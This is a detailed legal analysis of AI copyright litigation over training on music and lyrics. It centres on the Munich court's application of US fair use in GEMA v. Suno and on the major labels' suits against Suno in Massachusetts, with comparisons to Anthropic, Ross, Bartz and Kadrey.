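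Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, Ross's system created no new text, and the court made a point of saying that this was not a generative AI case. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, still treats the reasoning as a warning to generative AI developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court on fair use and on merger, the rule that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The merger objection would not help Suno much, since there are many ways to write a song.

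### Concord v. Anthropic

Of the four cases, the one against Anthropic is the closest to GEMA's. As music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO rely on rights in musical works, although only in the lyrics. They sued in 2023 over hundreds of songs, including ones recorded by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to ban the training while the case was pending, but did not decide whether it was fair use.

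A year later the publishers asked Lee to rule that both the training and Claude's outputs infringed 499 songs and that neither was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Their motion raises a question that was missing from *Bartz*, namely what happens when a model does give users the protected text. Anthropic responded with its own motion in April 2026, arguing that training was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics in the outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

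Anthropic also said it had no particular need for these lyrics, which were a small part of its training data. In August, the publishers argued that if Anthropic did not need the lyrics, it had no justification for copying them, and that Claude's lyric outputs showed its real reason for doing so (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarises the filing). The first argument may be too broad, because a model trained on billions of texts can do without almost any one of them, and so hardly any developer could show that it needed a particular work. The second depends on evidence about what Claude produces and for whom.

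Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. She seemed open to the idea that training on lyrics was fair use and said "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. The hearing also covered the publishers' claim that Claude can produce competing works, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). At a second hearing on 30 October, Lee called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her remarks were mixed and are weak evidence of how she will rule. No decision had been reported by early December.

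In a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, the publishers are also suing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A judge dismissed the claims in that suit on 4 November but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### From books to music generators

None of these rulings binds the judges in the label cases. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are trial court decisions from California, and the Third Circuit's authority does not extend to Massachusetts or New York. The arguments can still apply to the label cases, some more easily than others.

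Suno and Udio can use Alsup's view of the first factor. Their models also learn from existing works to produce new ones, and if copyright isn't concerned with competition from new works, it doesn't matter that the works are songs. Chhabria's finding is harder to apply, because it rested partly on the many things Llama can do besides writing books, whereas a music generator takes in songs and produces songs. The Copyright Office considered this use specifically and concluded that a system trained on recordings to generate new ones is meant to serve the same market and satisfy the same desire for entertainment, which makes the use modestly transformative at best. *Ross* also gives the labels limited support, though it concerned a search engine. Suno and Udio can fairly respond that Ross only retrieved existing passages, while their services generate new recordings.

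Like the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, and unlike GEMA, the labels do not currently allege that Suno's outputs infringe. Their fourth-factor case therefore depends heavily on dilution, and music may suit that theory better than books do. Many streaming services divide a pool of revenue according to each track's share of plays, so every play of an AI-made song reduces the payment per play for all other songs, even if those songs are played as often as before. The labels could try to measure this effect, whereas the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* offered no comparable evidence.

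Suno and Udio have two good replies. First, American law lets anyone record an imitation of a performance, so the labels would be asking a court to count competition from soundalikes as harm even though Congress chose to permit them. The labels can answer that the permission covers the imitation, not the copying of recordings to build a machine that makes it. Second, the unlicensed copying may not have caused the harm, because a generator trained entirely on licensed music could flood the market just as well. To answer this, the labels would need evidence that the unlicensed recordings made the outputs better or more numerous than licensed ones would have.

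The music licensing deals could also matter. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees, but Bibas counted harm to a potential market for data to train legal AI (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). Labels that have sold training licences to Suno and Udio can point to an existing market, which makes the loss easier to prove. The argument is still circular, as Chhabria objected, because a company owes a fee only if its use is not fair.

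The comparison with piracy is less exact, because Alsup condemned taking books from pirate sites when Anthropic could have bought them, whereas the songs on YouTube were free to hear, often with the owner's permission. Suno and Udio still had no permission to keep copies. A judge who followed Alsup could treat stream-ripping as an infringement separate from the training. A judge who followed Chhabria would ask what the copies were for, and the labels would again have to prove harm to the market.

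## How the Munich court applied American fair use

The Munich court was the first to rule on fair use for a music generator. GEMA's original claim against Suno concerned the models and songs that Suno offered in Germany. In October 2025, nine months into the case, GEMA added a claim about the training, which both sides agreed had taken place only in the United States. The court accepted the claim, applied American copyright law to it and held that fair use did not excuse Suno's copying. Its main reason was that Suno's models had produced songs very close to the originals.

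### Jurisdiction over training in America

Section 32 of the German Code of Civil Procedure lets a claimant sue at the place of the wrong, so a German court can normally judge a company from outside the EU only for infringements it commits in Germany. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that this rule alone would not have allowed the Munich court to judge what Suno did in America.

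GEMA relied on Section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act, which requires a collecting society to sue either where the infringement happened or where the infringer has its seat. If this gives several courts jurisdiction over the same infringer, the society may bring all its claims in one of them. Suno did not dispute that the Munich court could hear the claims about infringements in Germany. The court held that GEMA could therefore add its claims about the training in the United States.

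Section 131 does not specify whether the "several courts" may include foreign ones. Germany has no general statute on jurisdiction over defendants from outside the EU, so its courts extend the rules on local jurisdiction to international cases, a practice lawyers call dual functionality. In *Muscles from Munich*, Lutzi (2026) describes Section 131 as a little-known rule clearly meant to divide cases among German courts, but finds nothing in its wording that excludes an international reading.

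Suno argued that the history of the rule on where a collecting society can sue supported a narrower reading. Berlin courts had once let the collecting society sue concert organisers in the city where the society was based, wherever the concert took place. Lawmakers in the 1960s wanted to spare organisers the journey, so they moved these cases to the place of the infringement. To avoid overburdening the society, they let it combine its claims when the same person infringed in several places, and gave the example of a travelling organiser. The court replied that lawmakers had deliberately used general wording, and that the only condition for combining claims was that the infringer be the same.

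Suno also argued that international law did not allow a German court to judge purely American conduct. The court answered that a state may enforce its judgments only on its own territory, but may hear a case about foreign conduct if the state has a genuine link to that conduct. It found that link in the protection German law gives to societies that enforce the rights of many authors collectively. If a further connection with Germany were required, the court considered GEMA's seat, the mostly German authors and the closely related German infringements sufficient.

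Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026) calls this reading experimental. The law firm objects that a claimant's seat is generally irrelevant to jurisdiction, and that the authors' nationality cannot matter when the rights in question are American. Both objections are sound. A better reason to hear the American claims is that the court had to examine the same songs, models and outputs for the German claims anyway. But the same would be true if a record label sued, so this does not explain why only collecting societies should have this advantage.

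Lutzi considers the result an "exorbitant" advantage for the claimant, but suggests it can be explained by German law, which regulates collecting societies heavily and obliges them to grant licences on appropriate terms. A label, by contrast, can refuse to license its recordings, whatever the price offered. The court cited his article when it justified the special treatment.

A record label could not use Section 131, because it covers only claims by a collecting society over rights that the society administers. A label could sue Suno in Munich over copies or outputs in Germany, but the ordinary rule would not let it add claims over training in America. It might try Section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which GEMA pleaded as a fallback and which allows a suit where the defendant has property. German courts also require a sufficient connection with Germany under that section, which an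 American label would struggle to show for copying in America. This limit matters more to German rightsholders than to Universal and Sony, which can sue Suno in Massachusetts, where it is based.

### The choice of American law

Under Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation, an EU law on cross-border claims outside contract, a court decides a copyright claim by the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. The regulation applies even if that country is outside the EU. GEMA sought protection for the United States, so the court had to apply the American Copyright Act to the training. It still used German law for some parts of the claim:

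| Question | Law the Munich court applied |
|---|---|
| Could it hear the claim? | German |
| Had the songwriters transferred their rights to GEMA? | German |
| What did the evidence prove about the models? | German |
| Did the training infringe, and was it fair use? | American |
| Who had to prove the effect on the market? | American |

In its fair use analysis, the court used its finding, made under German rules of evidence, that the models had memorised the six songs. An American judge or jury, hearing different experts under different rules, might not have made the same finding. American law hurt Suno on the burden of proof. Citing a German rule that can require the other side to supply details, Suno wanted GEMA to disclose licence fees or revenue for each song to show whether GEMA's income had fallen. The court refused because the law that governs the claim also determines who bears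 the burden of proof, and American law requires the defendant to prove fair use.

German judges must find out foreign law for themselves, including how foreign courts apply it. Section 293 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets them choose between appointing an expert and doing their own research. Suno asked for an expert, and Lutzi had thought before the judgment that the court might appoint one. The court decided it didn't need one and used the US statute, the American decisions that the parties had submitted, and the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, 31 of the judgment's 137 pages deal with American law.

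### The four factors

GEMA's American claim concerned only the copies that Suno made for training. Suno had copied the songs by downloading them, converting them into other formats and backing them up, which was enough to infringe unless fair use applied. The court did not rule on whether a song memorised in a model is a copy under American law, although its ruling under German law depended largely on the same question. GEMA did not claim that Suno's outputs infringed American copyright, but used them as evidence of what the training copies were for.

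The Munich Regional Court I decided all four fair use factors against Suno.

On the purpose and character of the use, the court accepted that training a music generator can in general be transformative, because it uses new technology to make new music. But it read *Warhol*, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision, as requiring it to examine the specific use of these six songs. It found that use was not transformative, because Suno's models had memorised the songs and produced outputs that added nothing significantly new and that people could play and enjoy in the same way as the originals. Suno had intended to build something quite different from a music library, but the court looked at the objective purpose of the use instead.

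The court contrasted the case with American rulings on image search. Search engines had shown small copies of whole photographs that helped users find the websites with the originals, whereas Suno's outputs were for listening. Suno's use was also commercial, because full access required a subscription.

The court compared the American and European tests for whether the outputs were close enough to the originals. American courts ask whether an ordinary listener would find that the new song takes substantial protected elements from the old one. The court thought this matched the European test of whether those elements are recognisable. It had already found them recognisable in the outputs, so it reached the same result under American law.

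The court also held that Suno had not explained why it needed these particular songs. This is a weak argument against Suno, because hardly any developer could show that it needed any one work.

The court treated the way Suno had obtained the songs as bad faith. American authorities disagree on whether bad faith matters to fair use. In *Harper & Row* (1985), the Supreme Court counted it against a magazine that it had "knowingly exploited a purloined manuscript". Pierre Leval, an American judge and influential writer on fair use, argued that copyright law does not punish authors for lying or stealing to get their information. The Munich court took the middle position that unlawful acquisition weighs significantly against the user but does not rule out fair use. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said it was justified to doubt that bad faith has any role in fair use. The Munich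 court cited that decision on other points but not on this one. The omission does not change the result, because the court said the first factor went against Suno even without bad faith.

In the same analysis, the court found that Suno had broken the American ban on bypassing access controls. Like Udio, Suno argued that the rolling cipher restricts copying, not access. The court cited three American decisions that treated the cipher as an access control, and said that a rightsholder can control both access and copying.

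**Nature of the works.** The songs were creative, and the outputs showed that Suno had taken their creative elements as well as general musical information. Suno replied that the songs had already been published. The court held that although fair use is nearly impossible when the copied work is unpublished, publication does not count in a defendant's favor.

**Amount.** Suno had copied the songs in full. American courts sometimes allow this when the copies stay inside a technical process, as when a software company copies a rival's program to learn how to make its own product compatible. The Munich court held that this did not apply to Suno because the songs reappeared in the outputs. It contrasted Suno with Google Books, which showed at most three snippets per search, each about an eighth of a page. Suno argued that a model can learn how a song develops only from complete recordings. The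 court replied that this was true of music in general and so did not explain why Suno needed these six songs. That reply is open to the same objection as before.

**Effect on the market.** GEMA defined the market as music for listening, including downloads, streaming, radio and television. The court found that Suno's outputs could replace the originals in that market, because even users who paid nothing could play them, and users could save and publish them. It did not consider lost fees for training licences, because GEMA had not relied on that market, and so it avoided the circular argument, rejected by both California judges, that losing those fees counts as market harm. The court did not need the theory of market dilution, because it had found outputs close to particular songs.

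### How the court used Bartz and Kadrey

Suno relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which it described as the only two American decisions on the subject. The court distinguished both cases because neither involved outputs that reproduced substantial parts of a book. Suno replied that Meta had won *Kadrey* even though an expert got its Llama model to repeat small excerpts in 60 per cent of attempts, and that Suno, like Meta, had safeguards. The court thought a few words from a book were not comparable with a recognisable song.

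*Kadrey* supports the Munich court well on market harm. Judge Chhabria wrote that if Llama could generate significant portions of the books, people might read those outputs instead. The Munich court also cited his footnote on models designed to create works substantially similar to their training material. That description fits Suno less well, because nobody showed that Suno had designed its models to repeat songs. The same footnote mentions models designed to make competing works that are not substantially similar, which is closer to what a music generator does.

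*Bartz* supports the Munich court less strongly than the court claimed. Judge Alsup remarked that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. The Munich court took this to mean that such outputs would have changed his view of the training. He may have meant only that the plaintiffs could have sued over the outputs separately, and that the training would still have been fair use.

The court also misdescribed the facts of *Bartz*. It assumed that Anthropic had trained on books it had bought and had so far only stored the pirated ones in its library. Anthropic drew its training books from the whole library, and Alsup found the training fair while condemning the pirated library separately. The error weakens the court's use of *Bartz* to argue that ripping songs from YouTube counts against the training itself, but it does not affect the distinction based on outputs.

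The Third Circuit decided *Ross* two months after the Munich judgment. GEMA could now cite *Ross* to argue that training can be unfair even when the outputs don't closely resemble the works used for training.

The Munich court limited its ruling by saying that not all models memorise their training data, and that refusing fair use "in this specific instance" would not hold back progress or competition. A developer whose outputs did not resemble the training songs could still argue that its use was transformative, and the ruling does not prevent a court from agreeing. The court responded to Suno's warning about innovation by saying that developers could take licences. It quoted Chhabria, who had called the idea that paying for books would stop AI development "nonsense".

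### Market harm and what visitors type

Suno argued that its outputs could hardly harm the market if GEMA needed many identical prompts to get them. GEMA had entered the same prompt four times for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit. The court answered that because Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month, the effect would be significant even if only one prompt in four or one in 176 produced a song close to the original.

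The court did not multiply these figures. The LG München I judgment puts the exact number at 2.21 million visitors, in October 2024. If each of them entered one prompt like GEMA's, the results for that month would be:

- **At one in 176:** 2,210,000 ÷ 176 = about 12,600 similar outputs.
- **At one in four:** 2,210,000 ÷ 4 = 552,500 similar outputs.

Neither rate is a measured frequency, because GEMA chose the most striking output for each song. GEMA said that its other prompts had also produced infringing songs, which would make the true rates higher. But Freshfields reports that GEMA refused to submit the other outputs, so the court could not check. Each prompt also produces two recordings, so one similar output from 176 prompts is one recording in 352.

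The assumption about visitors is a bigger problem, because GEMA's prompts contained the complete original lyrics. TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno, another landmark AI copyright case from Germany* doubts that many people who want to hear "Rasputin", another of the six songs, would use Suno to make a copy when they can play the original for free on YouTube. If one visitor in a thousand entered such a prompt once, the same rates would give about 13 or 550 similar outputs a month. Repeated prompts would raise these numbers, but the share of visitors who enter a known song's lyrics matters far more, and neither side measured it.

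GEMA did show that some people use Suno in this way. It cited forum posts and YouTube tutorials on making AI covers of famous songs, and a post by one of Suno's investors, who said she now did most of her listening on Suno. The tutorials don't show how common the practice is. TechnoLlama suspects that many AI covers come from recordings that users upload themselves, and the harm from those covers is not a result of the training. A heavy metal version of a pop song may also attract different listeners than the original does. Suno said that it now blocks users from entering protected lyrics, and GEMA replied that the filters were not there when it sued.

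The arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of actual harm, but the court had better reasons for its conclusion. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court told judges to ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. If every music generator returned recognisable versions of existing songs on request, songwriters could lose licensing income, even if few people request such versions on Suno today. Suno also had the burden of proof and was better placed than GEMA to know what its users type. It offered no evidence for its claim that users do not use the service to listen to music. In *Kadrey*, by contrast, Meta had submitted expert evidence on book sales.

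The court found mainly that Suno had failed to disprove harm. An American judge would also place the burden on Suno, but would probably have more data, because each side can demand the other's records before trial. German procedure has no equivalent, so GEMA had to rely on its own prompts and public posts.

### Six songs and millions of recordings

Critics object most that the court inferred the purpose of the training from a few selected outputs. Freshfields argue that the court focused too much on individual songs and ignored the overall use of the model, which they consider clearly highly transformative. They also find the evidence on purpose and market harm thin. Suno had similarly argued that any infringing outputs were extremely rare and did not change the basic character of the training. It said its parameters lacked the space to store even one per cent of the training data.

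The court answered that the infringements had happened, were serious and were the subject of the case. A good argument for this is that the owner of "Forever Young" is suing over that song, and should not have to accept a copy of it just because the model did not memorise a million others. *Warhol* also requires courts to look at the particular use the owner complains about.

But the Munich court's approach has an awkward result. Suno copied all the songs in the same way and for the same reason, before anyone had entered a prompt. Yet the copying would be unfair for songs that the model happened to memorise and might be fair for the rest, and the developer could learn which songs the model had memorised only after training. An American court could avoid this by treating the training as one use and any infringing output as a separate wrong. That would still protect the songwriters, but they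 would have to find the infringing outputs first.

One clear example for each of the six songs may be enough to show that Suno's models could reproduce them, so GEMA's method of selection matters less on that point than critics suggest. It matters much more for market harm, which depends on how often the models reproduce the songs. A random sample of real users' prompts would have been far better evidence of that frequency.

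### Judging American law without an expert

Freshfields also argue that the court should have appointed an expert on American law, because fair use is notoriously difficult. Transnational Litigation Blog defends the judges, saying that they had good access to American sources and "a solid understanding" of them, and that they engaged seriously with *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. TechnoLlama also thinks the court reasoned well about fair use, despite its doubts about the prompts and the court's reach.

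Most of the court's fair use analysis was sound. It used the correct statute and leading cases, put the burden of proof on the correct party and presented the disagreement between Judges Alsup and Chhabria fairly. An expert would probably have caught its mistake about the books in *Bartz* and its failure to discuss *Google v. Oracle*. Neither error decides the case, but both concern how much weight to give Suno's stream-ripping. An expert could not have told the court how American law treats a generator that memorises songs, because no American court had decided that question.

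### Why the ruling does not bind American courts

American judges follow Congress and higher American courts in interpreting the Copyright Act. A foreign court's interpretation does not bind them, even if that court applies the statute correctly. The judge in Boston may still adopt any reasoning in the Munich judgment that seems convincing, as with an academic article.

The labels would find it hard to use the court's main reason because it depends on infringing outputs, which the labels do not currently allege. They could more easily cite the court's remarks on stream-ripping, which concern how Suno obtained the recordings rather than what its models produced.

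The Munich court ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States, but it is unclear whether an American court would enforce that order. GEMA's main claim for the ruling is that it can "now enforce our rights in countries including the United States". That claim is premature, because the Munich court itself said that a state cannot enforce its judgments on foreign territory without the other state's consent. TechnoLlama does not expect an American court to enforce the order, nor does it expect the jurisdiction ruling to survive review.

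Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Throwing comity to the wind, German court rules that U.S. company Suno* (2026) objects more broadly on grounds of comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' legal systems. It argues that countries usually leave conduct abroad to the courts of the place where it happened, and notes that the EU made its own argument about territorial limits in *Abitron v. Hetronic*, an American trademark case. The comparison is imperfect because *Abitron* concerned the use of American law against sales in Europe, whereas the Munich court applied American law to copying in America. The Munich court did decide an unsettled question of American law before any American court had, though it did not impose German copyright rules on Suno's training.

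Suno cannot ignore the order even if American courts refuse to enforce it, because the company has customers in Germany and keeps its models on servers there. A German court could fine Suno for training in America that an American court might later find lawful.

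## Universal and Sony v. Suno in Massachusetts

The major labels' main case against Suno is in the federal court in Boston, before Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV. Universal, Sony and Warner filed it on 24 June 2024 over the work of artists "from Chuck Berry to Mariah Carey", according to ABC News' *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement*. Warner later settled, and its companies left the case in January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. Universal and Sony have since added an anti-circumvention claim and filed a second suit. Saylor has not ruled on fair use in either case and is unlikely to before the second half of 2027.

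### Copying recordings for training

The labels' central claim is that Suno infringed as soon as it copied recordings to build its models, before any user typed a prompt. In their amended complaint, UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment say that filters to stop the models from repeating songs would not undo that infringement.

The complaint has a separate claim for recordings made before 15 February 1972. Federal copyright did not originally cover them, but Congress gave them similar protection in 2018. Many of the labels' best-known examples are among these older recordings.

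When the labels sued, they did not know what was in Suno's training data, which Suno had told them was "confidential business information", so they tried to infer it from the outputs. They gave Suno the original lyrics of famous songs with descriptions of the style, then compared the results with the originals in musical notation. They obtained 29 outputs resembling Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and ten resembling Bill Haley's "Rock Around the Clock". Another output began with the audio signature of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt had not mentioned him.

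These tests were good evidence that Suno's models had learned the songs, but weaker evidence that Suno had copied the labels' recordings. Notation shows melody and rhythm, which belong to the composition, and a model could have learned Berry's melody from a cover version. The producer's signature is stronger evidence because it is part of the recorded sound, but it appears on records by several artists, so it does not identify a particular recording.

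The labels now have more direct evidence. In its 2024 answer, Suno said it had built its model by showing it tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included the labels', according to PayAuthors. Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* reports that the Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade body, called the companies' answers "a major concession". In May 2025, Suno said in reply to the labels' written questions that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube with the open-source tools YT-DL and YT-DLP. The labels later gained access to the training data. Suno has asked the court to keep the total number of files confidential, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings v. Suno*.

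The first case therefore depends mainly on fair use. Suno argues that any copying took place in a technical process that the public never saw and was done to make a new product. The labels reply that Suno used their recordings only to make competing music. They also say that a customer who would have paid to license a recording can now generate a soundalike at almost no cost.

### Imitation under Section 114(b)

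Section 114(b) lets anyone imitate a recording, but only if the imitation consists "entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds". The owner still controls whether others may duplicate the recording's actual sounds, directly or indirectly, or remix or rearrange them.

Section 114(b) does not protect Suno's training copies, because a file downloaded from YouTube contains the actual sounds of the recording. The labels also generated a song called "Prancing Queen" with the prompt "70s pop", and they say that even a devoted ABBA fan would struggle to tell its vocals from the band's. Under section 114(b), that resemblance does not infringe the copyright in any ABBA recording if Suno's system produced new sounds.

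This fits the labels' decision not to allege infringing outputs for now. They reserve a claim over outputs that "directly or indirectly recapture portions" of their recordings, a phrase close to the statute's wording.

It is unclear when an AI output would recapture a recording. Suno can argue that its models store no audio files and generate every sound anew. The labels could answer that Suno derived the models' parameters from the actual sounds, so an almost exact reproduction would recapture those sounds indirectly. The word "entirely" also helps the labels, because an output that contained even a short passage of the original sounds would fall outside the permission to imitate. Saylor does not have to decide this in the labels' case unless they change their claim.

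The labels' choice also helps Suno and Udio, which pointed out in their 2024 answers that the complaints did not treat any output as infringing. This supports the argument that the training copies were a step towards lawful new recordings. Suno's argument would be much weaker if the labels could prove that outputs contained their sounds, but the labels would then have to prove copying output by output.

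### Why the Munich reasoning does not carry over

GEMA sued over compositions, so the limit in Section 114(b) did not apply to its claims. The Munich court could therefore rely on recognisable melodies in the outputs both to find memorisation and to reject fair use.

The labels could not use those outputs in the same way, because proving that a model retains a melody does not prove that it retains the recording. They would need evidence about the recorded sounds, such as an output whose audio matches part of the original.

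Some of the Munich court's other points do apply to recordings. Suno copied complete tracks, took them from YouTube without permission and built a commercial service that makes music for listening. These facts count against Suno whichever copyright is at issue, although an American judge might give them less weight if there are no infringing outputs.

The labels' position depends partly on the fact that they are suing as record labels rather than as publishers. Universal and Sony also have publishing businesses, and Universal is suing Anthropic as a publisher over song lyrics. Publishers could bring a claim about Suno's outputs much closer to GEMA's. One publisher, Round Hill Music, sued Suno and the data-scraping firm Bright Data on 17 August 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026).

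### Does the rolling cipher control access?

In September 2025, the labels asked to add a claim about the YouTube downloads. The claim gives them a way to win even if the training was fair use, because they contend that fair use does not excuse bypassing an access control.

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act distinguishes access controls, which prevent people from reaching a work, from copy controls, which prevent people from copying a work they can already reach. It prohibits supplying tools to bypass either kind, but the act of bypassing is illegal only for access controls. If YouTube's rolling cipher is only a copy control, Suno did not violate Section 1201 by bypassing it, although the resulting copies could still infringe copyright.

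Suno opposed the claim in October 2025, arguing that the labels were conflating "accessing" songs with "copying" them (Bloomberg Law, *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels’ Request to Add Piracy Claim*, 2025). Anyone can play the songs on YouTube for free, and the labels' own complaint describes the cipher as a barrier to downloading and making permanent copies. Suno's lawyer added in a letter to the court that the law protects access to works, not access to files (Lovejoy, *Response to Notice of Supplemental Authority*, 2026).

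There is good reason to distinguish access to a work from access to a file. Anything that prevents downloading also prevents access to a downloadable file. If blocking access to a file were enough to make something an access control, almost every copy control would be one, and the separate rule for copy controls would have little purpose.

The labels argue that Suno used outside software to reach the hidden media file without permission. They say YouTube's permission to play a song in its player does not cover opening the file in another way. In April 2026, a New York judge allowed a similar claim against Udio, and the labels sent Saylor the decision the next day. Lovejoy objected that the New York judge had spent only two paragraphs on the question and had let the claim proceed while admitting he did not know how the cipher worked.

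Saylor allowed the labels to add the claim on 18 August 2026. At this stage he had to assume that their factual allegations were true. Neither the Supreme Court nor the federal appeals court for Massachusetts had interpreted this part of the Act, so Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, turned to decisions from elsewhere:

| Case | Protective measure | What the defendant did | Result |
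|---|---|---|---|
| *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017) | Encryption that licensed disc players could unlock | Decrypted film discs with other software | It bypassed an access control |
| *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) | An electronic check between a printer and its toner cartridge | Sold chips that passed the check | There was no access control, because buyers could read the printer's program directly from its memory |
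| *Digital Drilling v. Petrolink* (2020) | A USB key needed to use the owner's program | Opened the database with other software | There was no effective access control, because the database was open by another route |
| *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004) | A password | Used a password issued to someone else | It did not bypass the measure |

Saylor reasoned that a protective measure can be an access control even when access is free. The test is whether the ordinary way of viewing the work passes through the measure. He wrote that a disc's encryption would still be an access control if film studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

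The complaint did not explain how YouTube's player finds the media file. Saylor thought it reasonable to infer that the player has to decode the hidden address each time someone plays a video. If so, every listener reaches the song through the cipher, and Suno cannot rely on *Lexmark*, where there was another way to reach the work. If evidence shows that the player can reach the songs without the cipher, *Lexmark* would favour Suno.

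Suno could also win because of how its software works. Saylor said it was unclear whether YT-DL and YT-DLP use a key that YouTube issues, bypass the cipher altogether or do something in between. If they used YouTube's own process, Suno could compare itself to the company that used somebody else's password, because it would have lacked permission but not bypassed the measure. The labels would compare Suno to VidAngel, which also had a lawful way to watch the films but chose a different way to decrypt them. How the software works seems a more promising defence for Suno than the fact that songs on YouTube are free to play.

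The Munich court had decided the point against Suno 18 days earlier, but Saylor concluded that he first needed evidence about the technology. That was sensible, because the legal classification depends on technical facts that the complaint did not contain. The federal appeals court in New York had also asked for arguments on the question in *Yout v. Recording Industry Association of America*. A ruling there would bind the judge in Sony's case against Udio, but not Saylor.

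In its answer to the amended complaint, Suno admitted using YT-DLP but disputed the labels' standing to sue over the circumvention. YouTube, which operates the cipher, is not a party to the case. The labels say the circumvention harmed them by making large-scale infringement possible. A fair use ruling for Suno would weaken that argument, because the training would not count as infringement. The labels could still argue that the downloads were a separate infringement.

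### The refusal to add 61,026 recordings

After examining the training data, the labels asked to add 61,026 recordings to the 560 in the case. The labels had identified the additional recordings with Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings by their audio fingerprints. They argued that these recordings raised no new legal theory and required no more evidence from Suno.

Saylor refused the additions in a second order on 18 August. They would have made the case about 110 times as large. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026), he wrote that the scale of an alleged infringement is no defence, but that the additions would cause obvious complexity and delay. He added that a decision on fair use would "likely resolve the predominant issue in this case" and that Suno was entitled to a timely one.

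The judge said the labels could still bring the claims in a separate suit, which would probably come to him. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* describes this as the lesser of two unappealing options for a case close to the end of fact discovery, when each side collects evidence from the other.

If Saylor judges the training as a single use, a fair use ruling on 560 recordings could largely decide the issue for the rest because, according to Suno, the claims, facts and defences are the same. If he instead followed the Munich court and asked what the models had retained or reproduced from each song, the ruling would not settle the other claims.

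### The second suit and the v6 models

Universal and Sony filed the separate suit on 18 September 2026, with nine Sony affiliates as additional plaintiffs. It covers 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than the labels had tried to add to the first case. Like the amended complaint in that case, it makes separate claims for newer recordings, older recordings and circumvention.

The labels say they named only 560 recordings in 2024 because Suno would not say what it had trained on. As evidence of harm to the market, they cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI-made tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. The report shows how quickly people produce such tracks, but the dilution argument needs figures on plays or revenue, because a track that nobody plays takes little from other artists.

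The new suit also concerns v6, the family of models that Suno launched on 9 September, when it retired its earlier ones. Campbell reports that the labels argue Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. If they are right, the case threatens Suno's current product as well as challenging its past conduct.

Suno says it built v6 from scratch. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that the training data "doesn't include data from Universal or Sony". He described it as licensed music combined with user data. Suno says this user data consists of preferences, not uploaded audio. The company records signals about which of the two versions of each song a user prefers.

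Suno's account still leaves a connection between v6 and the earlier models. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that the company used what it had learned from those models about the technology and users' preferences. Many of these preferences came from users comparing songs made by models that Suno had trained on unlicensed recordings. However, learning which songs people prefer does not require copying any label's recording, so this connection alone would be a weak basis for an infringement claim.

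The labels would have a stronger factual case if Suno had trained v6 on songs generated by the earlier models. Suno's terms of service give it broad permission to use both users' submissions and the service's output to improve its models, but this does not prove that Suno trained v6 on those songs. Even if it did, Section 114(b) could be an obstacle. A generated song that only imitates a recording does not contain the recording's sounds, so copying the song would not necessarily copy the recording. The labels would have to show that the generated songs contained some of the original sounds, or that Suno used their recordings directly.

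In its answer of 20 October, Suno again admitted taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP and denied that this was unlawful. It also said that it did not know whether the labels owned the 60,202 recordings. Besides fair use, PayAuthors lists these defences:

- **Copyright misuse and unclean hands:** Suno says that the labels are using their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music.
- **Licence:** Suno says it had permission for at least some of the copying.
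- **Trivial or innocent copying:** Suno says that any copying was too slight to matter, or that it did not know it was infringing.
- **Invalid registrations:** Suno challenges the registration of the copyrights.
- **Limitation:** Suno says that the labels sued too late.

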